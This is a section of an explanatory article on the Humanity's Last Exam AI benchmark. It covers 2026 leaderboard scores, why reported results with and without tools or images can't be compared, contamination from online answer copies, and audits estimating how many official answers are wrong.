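| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 58.7% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 64.5% |

The exam has 2,500 questions, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about one point, and the last two results are effectively equal. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported 56.0% for Kimi K3, the highest score for an open model on the list.

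Developers adopted this exam much faster than the other benchmarks. Within 15 months, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance had joined OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in citing it, while MMLU took more than two years to become a prominent target and ARC-AGI took about five. Its prominence was brief. By November 2026, it was missing from the GPT-6.2 launch graphs that thezvi listed, so the 64.7% is better read as the mid-2026 record than as the best score at the end of the year.

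### Why the published scores can't be compared

The exam has several kinds of score, and reports often mix them up. Some developers let their models search the web and run code, and some leave out the questions with images. Grok 4 alone has four common results:

| System | Tools | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | No | All | About 25% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | All 2,500 | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Yes | All 2,500 | 44.4% |
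| Grok 4 Heavy | Yes | 2,158 without images | 50.7% |

The first figure comes from systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* and the others from Zoom. Grok 4 Heavy is a more expensive version of Grok 4 in which several agents work on each question.

The last two rows suggest that Grok 4 Heavy had trouble with images. A score of 44.4% on 2,500 questions is 1,110 correct answers, and 50.7% on 2,158 is about 1,094. That leaves only 16 correct answers on the 342 questions with images, or about 5%, if xAI ran both tests under the same conditions. The same calculation gives about 45% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Leaving out the images therefore raises some models' scores much more than others'.

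Whether a forecast came true can also depend on which score is used. Phan and colleagues thought in early 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Grok 4 Heavy did so in July on the questions without images. On all the questions, GPT-5.2 Pro reached exactly 50.0% with tools in December, and a system built by Zoom reached 53.0% two days before the year ended. But the exam's makers had tested models without tools, and the best scores without them were still only in the mid-30s by early 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru.

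By 2026, tools typically added between 7 and 11 points:

| Model | Apparently without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 42.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

The lower scores come from There's AI For That's ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which does not separate scores with tools from scores without them. It puts Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0%, 7.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. But Zoom lists the 54.0% as a score with tools, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.7% with tools. The two models were about equal, but a buyer who trusted the ranking would see a large lead for Kimi K2.6.

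Another list, Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only*, has the opposite problem. Its title limits it to the questions without images, but several of its figures match scores on the full exam. For example, it lists Kimi K2.5 at 50.2%, which is the model's score on the full exam in Zoom's list. The model scored 51.8% without the image questions.

Even under similar conditions, different testers get different results. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Scale AI measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.44%, 2 points above the 44.4% in the table. Scale AI's standard test doesn't allow tools, so the difference may come from the prompt, the model's settings or the program that marks the answers.

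An agent with web search may also find the answers in online copies of the exam. Zoom marks the systems whose developers said they had filtered out these pages. OpenAI's deep research and Grok 4 have no mark, though their developers may have used a filter without mentioning it. Zoom also warns that blocking only Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, isn't enough. Deep research may have had another advantage, because OpenAI tested it before the exam's makers removed the questions that were easiest to look up.

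### Whether developers changed course

OpenAI may have known about the exam before its release, since the paper lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Reuters had reported the plan in September. But Google had already launched a competing research agent in December 2024, according to Fortune, so search agents were products before the exam came out. OpenAI's agent also set a record on GAIA, a test of practical questions that are simple for people but hard for AI assistants, so it was good at more than exam questions.

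OpenAI's o3-mini is stronger evidence that the exam measured work developers were already doing. OpenAI released this reasoning model eight days after the exam, and its 13.4% on the questions without images is the highest score in the exam's revised paper. Its improvement over o1 was mostly in mathematics, where it scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%. In the humanities, it scored 5.2%, below o1's 8.8%. This fits OpenAI's earlier work on reasoning, which had concentrated on mathematics and programming. Developers who continued that work would have raised their scores on the exam without preparing for it.

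Developers may still have bought expert-written questions to do better on the exam. Scale AI already had a platform for hiring people with graduate degrees, and an exam on which every model did badly could help it sell those experts' work. But there is little public evidence that a leading developer bought such questions because of this exam. As with coding environments, a purchase alone wouldn't show that the exam was the reason. An order for short-answer questions chosen because current models failed them would be stronger evidence.

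Smaller companies provide better evidence that the exam redirected effort. Zoom, which sells video meetings and workplace software, built a system that briefly had the highest score on the company's own list. The start-up Poetiq reported 55.0% in February 2026. MiroMind AI tested its search agents on the questions without images over three rounds of releases, and its best score rose from 37.7% in November 2025 to 47.7% in March 2026. These companies probably wanted good research agents anyway, but the exam gave them a way to compare themselves with OpenAI and Google, and so a reason to work on questions that few customers would ask.

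Testing models on questions developers have not seen would show how much of the improvement was general skill. The exam's makers have a private set of such questions, but Scale AI said on its leaderboard page, last updated in August 2025, that it wasn't reporting scores on them. Readers therefore can't tell from the public scores how much of the improvement came from better knowledge and how much from memorised answers.

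Some researchers think hard exams have drawn attention away from reliability on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts in groups of four. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but on average they succeeded consistently across only 85.8% of the groups. The researchers blame this inconsistency on the way developers evaluate models.

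The drop is smaller than it looks. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its mistakes are independent, it would get all four questions in a group right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The study shows that the best models still make simple mistakes, but it doesn't show that developers would have fixed them by spending less effort on hard exams.

Humanity's Last Exam seems to have measured progress toward goals the leading developers already had. They were building reasoning models and research agents before its release, and MMLU and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, had long given them reasons to improve at expert questions. Without the new exam, they would probably have used other difficult tests to advertise the same models.

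### Disputed answers

In July 2025, four researchers at FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The figure applies only to those two subjects, which were difficult to check.

The exam's filter helps explain why so many answers could be wrong. If a contributor supplied a wrong answer, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong, so the question would pass. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers. Nearly all of these 3,500 would pass the filter, making up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that did. Reviewers could remove some of them but would miss others because of the five-minute limit.

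Phan and colleagues replied with their own audits. After checking 200 questions and removing similar problems elsewhere, they checked another 200 and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 20%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which they say is close to what FutureHouse did.

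They also gave reasons why an outside reviewer might wrongly reject an answer. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some contributors based questions on their own experiments, so the answers might not be in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option.

The old papers are a good reason to use several reviewers. The unpublished experiments are a weaker defence, because the makers had promised answers that were easy to verify. The last explanation can apply only to the 24% of questions that are multiple-choice. The makers also let contributors defend their questions during the audit. This could correct a reviewer's mistake, but it could also lower the disagreement rate if contributors argued well for a wrong answer. The makers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to correct and extend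 regularly.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam. Most of them work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Experts reviewed every question, and several models attempted each one eight times to help find doubtful answers. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts proposed corrections separately and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. The result was three groups:

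| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Corrected and then accepted | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The 73% can include questions whose official answers were correct. Ten of the 19 kinds of defect the researchers recorded concern the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. They also left a question in the uncertain group if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

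Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the overall gain came entirely from those questions, they would make up roughly a quarter of the exam (8.5/35, using midpoints), well above the makers' figure of 15.4%. This is only a rough check, since leaving out uncertain questions could also change the scores.

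Some of the gains may also come from the correction process. Models helped identify doubtful questions and suggest corrections, so the new answers may agree with models more often than they should. Experts had the final say, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Alibaba's effort is also an example of redirected work, because its experts had no reason to repair these particular questions except that developers used them to compare models.

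Artificial Analysis replaced the full exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, its own selection of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and models answer each question once, without tools. The name resembles that of GPQA Diamond, the part of GPQA with the strongest agreement among experts, which suggests that quality was one reason for the change. But the smaller set makes scores less precise. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the full exam. The questions are also public, so models can still memorise the answers.

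### What a very high score would mean

As on MMLU, wrong answers limit what a model can score through knowledge alone. If a share e of the official answers is wrong, the score is

S = (1 − e) × a + e × m

where a is the model's accuracy on sound questions and m is how often it gives the official answer to a faulty one. A model that knew everything and never repeated a wrong answer would score 1 − e. If every disputed answer were wrong, the range of error rates from the makers' audit would give these results:

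| Share of wrong answers | Highest score from knowledge alone | Accuracy on sound questions at a score of 64.7% | Wrong answers a model must match to score 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 72% | 50% |
| 15.4% | 84.6% | 76% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 81% | 75% |

If the model matches none of the wrong answers, as the third column assumes, Claude Mythos Preview's 64.7% understates how well it did on the sound questions. The real limit may be higher than the table shows, since some disputed answers will turn out to be right. A model could also match a few wrong answers by guessing, or by making the same mistake as the question's writer.

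Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* says human experts score about 90% in their own fields. That is hard to reconcile with the exam makers' central estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers, which would limit them to 84.6%. *AI models are nearing "Last Exam of Humanity"* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that Calvin Zhang of Scale AI suggested in March 2026 that some models could reach 100% within months or a year. To score 100% on the public questions, a model would have to give the official answer even where that answer was wrong. It could not match hundreds of wrong answers by guessing, so it would most likely have memorised them or found them online.
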